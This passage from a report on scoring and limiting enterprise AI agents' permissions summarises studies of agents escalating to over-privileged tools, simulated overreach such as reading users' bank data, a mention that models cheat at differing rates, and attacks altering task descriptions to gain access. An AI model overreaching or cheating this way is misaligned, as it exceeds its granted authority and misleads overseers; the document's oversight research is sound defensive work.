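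The system also has to detect the agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray*, reports that Microsoft is adding 35 types of locally run agent to those it can discover, for a total of 60. It is also giving more agents their own identities, separate from their users’. Without a separate identity, the repository agent’s behaviour would count towards the engineer’s risk level.

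| Use | Who supplies the inputs | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Google's self-assessment | The team responsible for the agent | Nobody has to |
| AIVSS release gate | An assessor, often from the same company | Whoever runs the gate, if they ask for evidence |
| AIUC-1 certification | The company | An outside auditor |
| Microsoft's continuous scores | Security sensors, and administrators who confirm a compromise | Security staff who review the record |

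### Permissions set for each task

A company can also limit an agent's scope directly by granting only the permissions each task needs. The system Noyan tested does this in three layers: a ceiling on permissions for each department, a small language model that predicts which permissions a task needs from its description, and fixed rules that remove dangerous combinations. Each of the 15 permissions has a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. Noyan trained the model on 500 invented tasks and tested it on another 100.

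| Layers in use | Average weight removed, out of 31 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Task model | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |
| Both, with the rules | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Together, the two layers removed most of the excess permission, leaving an average weight of 4.85 per task, of which about 0.5 was more than the task needed. However, they also withheld at least one required permission in 23% of tasks.

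Noyan set a standard for practical use in advance. The task model could not withhold a required permission in 10% or more of tasks, and its precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld required permissions in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the task model at the same setting, but it granted unnecessary ones in 42% of tasks, compared with 23%.

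The rules made no difference while the task model was working. When Noyan removed the model, the rules reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In nearly every case, the ceiling contained both permissions in a forbidden pair, although the task needed only one. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

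All 600 tasks were harmless, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. An attacker who can alter a task's description might get the model to grant more access. The risk is greater for the repository agent, because its task descriptions come partly from customers' bug reports. The department ceiling would still limit access, because it doesn't depend on the task description.

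### Rules written by users

Another approach is to let users set an agent's limits. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of doing this in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

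One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
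| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on each action individually (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people who had a model's help (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They got fewer prompts than people who decided on each action, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing the rules.

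Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked all of them without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never", but they could not have known that all of these actions would be overreach when they wrote the rule. It is also unclear why participants approved more overreach when prompted, since they saw only the actions their own rules had sent back to them.

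The simulation took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk, so people might be more careful in real use. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. The original random sample gave a similar result, with a gap of 25.0 points between the rules group and the group that approved everything.

A scorer who gives credit for "user-defined limits" should therefore check what those limits are. If the repository agent's rule for merging is "ask", the protection depends on how often engineers refuse a bad merge. Participants in all three groups reported about equal control, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal the difference.

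Such rules also need software that can recognise which tools delete, spend or send. In a separate simulation of "never" rules, Yan's classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

### Telling agents how privileged each tool is

The easiest intervention is to give the model more information without changing its permissions. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three with more privilege than the task needed, and any of the six could finish the job. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call worked.

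The models ran under five conditions: no extra help; an instruction to use the least privilege; labels giving each tool's type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10; both the instruction and the labels; and irrelevant labels giving each tool's response time. The main measure was premature escalation, or using a high-privilege tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The results for two models show why that measure isn't enough.

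| Model and condition | Premature escalation | Any use of a high-privilege tool | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, no help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, no help | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, labels | 5.7% | 71.3% | 5.7% |
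| DeepSeek-v3.2, instruction | 5.0% | 67.3% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, both | 0.9% | 51.3% | 30.7% |

Labels alone halved Qwen's premature escalation, but mostly by delaying it. In one scenario, where the task was to publish an article, Qwen with labels alone tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a high-privilege tool. When it also had the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, which worked. Labels cut DeepSeek's premature escalation by more than two-thirds, but DeepSeek used high-privilege tools in more scenarios than it did without them.

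Llama-3.1-8B is another case where the main measure makes the result look better than it is. Labels reduced its premature escalation from 12.9% to 3.9%, but its task completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2%. The drop was largely because it called nonexistent tools in 296 scenarios, up from 96 without labels.

The irrelevant labels produced no significant reduction on any model, so the information about privilege does seem to matter. It doesn't have to be exact, since most of the effect remained in a smaller test on two models when the researchers replaced 30% of the privilege labels with random numbers. But a model may also follow a wrong label, which is a risk if the tool's supplier writes it.

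Parkinson and colleagues recommend labels in addition to access controls. Even in the study's best condition, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a high-privilege tool. The study simulated the tools and errors and ran each condition only once, so the exact percentages may not hold for deployed agents.

### How using a score can spoil it

A score describes an agent as it was when someone assessed it, and there is good evidence that the things the score depends on change. Anthropic found that users loosen approvals as they gain experience, and Gray Swan found that models given the same scenarios cheat at very different rates. Noyan also warns that a provider may update the model behind a permission classifier without telling the company that relies on it, which could shift the balance between granting too much access and too little. Noyan does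 not measure this effect, and it is unknown how many approved agents have out-of-date scores.

The incentives suggest that teams may also improve their documentation instead of restricting the agent's permissions. A mitigation credit lowers an AIVSS score far more than a better Tools rating does, and a team with a deadline can fill in the mitigation field much faster than it can rebuild the agent's permissions.

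The experiments show a related problem, in which a measure improves but the thing it stands for doesn't. For example, DeepSeek's premature escalation fell, and adding Noyan's department ceiling to the task model produced a small gain, which came from two tasks where the ceiling removed a permission the task needed. Nobody was gaming either measure, but a company that paid bonuses for improving them would have rewarded both results.

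A company can also use a low score as a reason to give an agent more freedom. This is partly by design, since AURA's sample thresholds automatically approve low-scoring actions. It becomes a problem when the score was low because of supervision that the company then removes.

Under Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, the repository agent scores 15.6 with an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 9, which puts it in Tier 2. If an engineer starts reviewing more of its work and autonomy falls to 3, the score drops to 12.6 and the agent moves to Tier 3. A manager might then decide that a Tier 3 agent doesn't need the extra review. If the review stops, autonomy returns to 4 and the true score to 15.6, but the agent is still listed in Tier 3. A simple safeguard is to recalculate the score without a control before removing that control.

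### The case for imperfect scores

A company that rejects every unvalidated score still has to decide which agents to approve and what access to give them, and it will probably rely on habit or on whoever argues most confidently. A rough score can improve on that in several ways.

Scoring agents forces a company to inventory them, which is useful even if the scores are inaccurate. If scoring requires an owner and a purpose for every credential, someone has to find the agents that use those credentials. Microsoft argues that without a clear list of agents "governance is guesswork", and most enterprises in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had agents they didn't know about.

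A rough score can also show when an agent has far more access than it needs. Assessors may disagree about whether an agent's tools deserve 0.5 or 1.0, but they don't need a validated scale to see that thirty repositories is too many for an agent that maintains three. Noyan's crude department ceiling didn't vary by task, but it still removed more than a quarter of the weighted permissions.

Finally, a score can help a team decide which agents to review first. If a team has 200 agents and can review ten this month, it is sensible to start with those that read text from strangers and can change important systems, though nobody has measured how much better this is than picking at random. To check the score, the team could spend eight reviews on high-scoring agents and choose the other two at random from the rest. If reviewers keep finding serious problems in the randomly chosen agents, the score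 is failing to identify some risky ones.

A high score is enough reason to examine an agent more closely, but a low score is a much weaker reason to stop examining it, because a missing credential or an untested boundary can lower the score without lowering the risk.

### The repository agent's approval record

Suppose the company gives the repository agent its own account, with a token for only three repositories, and changes the hosting service's settings so that only engineers can merge. It also blocks the container from connecting directly to the internet. The company marks each input in its approval record as "tested" if someone deliberately tried to cross the boundary, "observed" if it comes from records of ordinary work, and "declared" if there is only a statement or a setting.

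| Input | Entry | Status | Date | Rescore when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | Versions named in the file | Declared | 1 December 2026 | Either changes |
| Tools | Six, including a shell | Declared | 1 December 2026 | Anyone adds or alters a tool |
| Write access | A write to a fourth repository failed, and one to a permitted repository worked | Tested | 2 December 2026 | The token or the account's rights change |
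| Merging | The hosting service refused the agent's attempt | Tested | 2 December 2026 | The merge settings change |
| Direct internet access | No connection reached the company's outside server | Tested | 2 December 2026 | The container or network rules change |
| Package service | No route to the internet | Declared | 1 December 2026 | Someone tests or updates the service |
| Repositories used | Read from three and wrote to two | Observed | 1–30 November 2026 | The agent uses another one |
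| Log coverage | At most 0.67 on one task | Observed | 20 November 2026 | The logging or the tools change |
| Engineer's review | An engineer reads every proposal, but the log doesn't record approvals | Declared | 1 December 2026 | The review is reduced or the log starts recording it |

The record supports a limited approval. The agent may repair tests and propose changes in the three repositories. It may not update libraries yet, because that requires the package service, which nobody has tested. The company turns off the agent's access to that service until someone tests it. The approval expires on 2 March 2027 even if nothing on the list changes. The three-month term is arbitrary, but an expiry date also covers changes that nobody thought to list.

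If the model's provider releases a new version on 10 December, the company has to repeat only some of its tests and records. The hosting service will refuse a write to a fourth repository whichever model sends it, so that test result still applies. The container needs another test, because a more capable model might find a way out that the old one missed. The November record of the repositories used describes the old model's behavior, so the company should start a new record.
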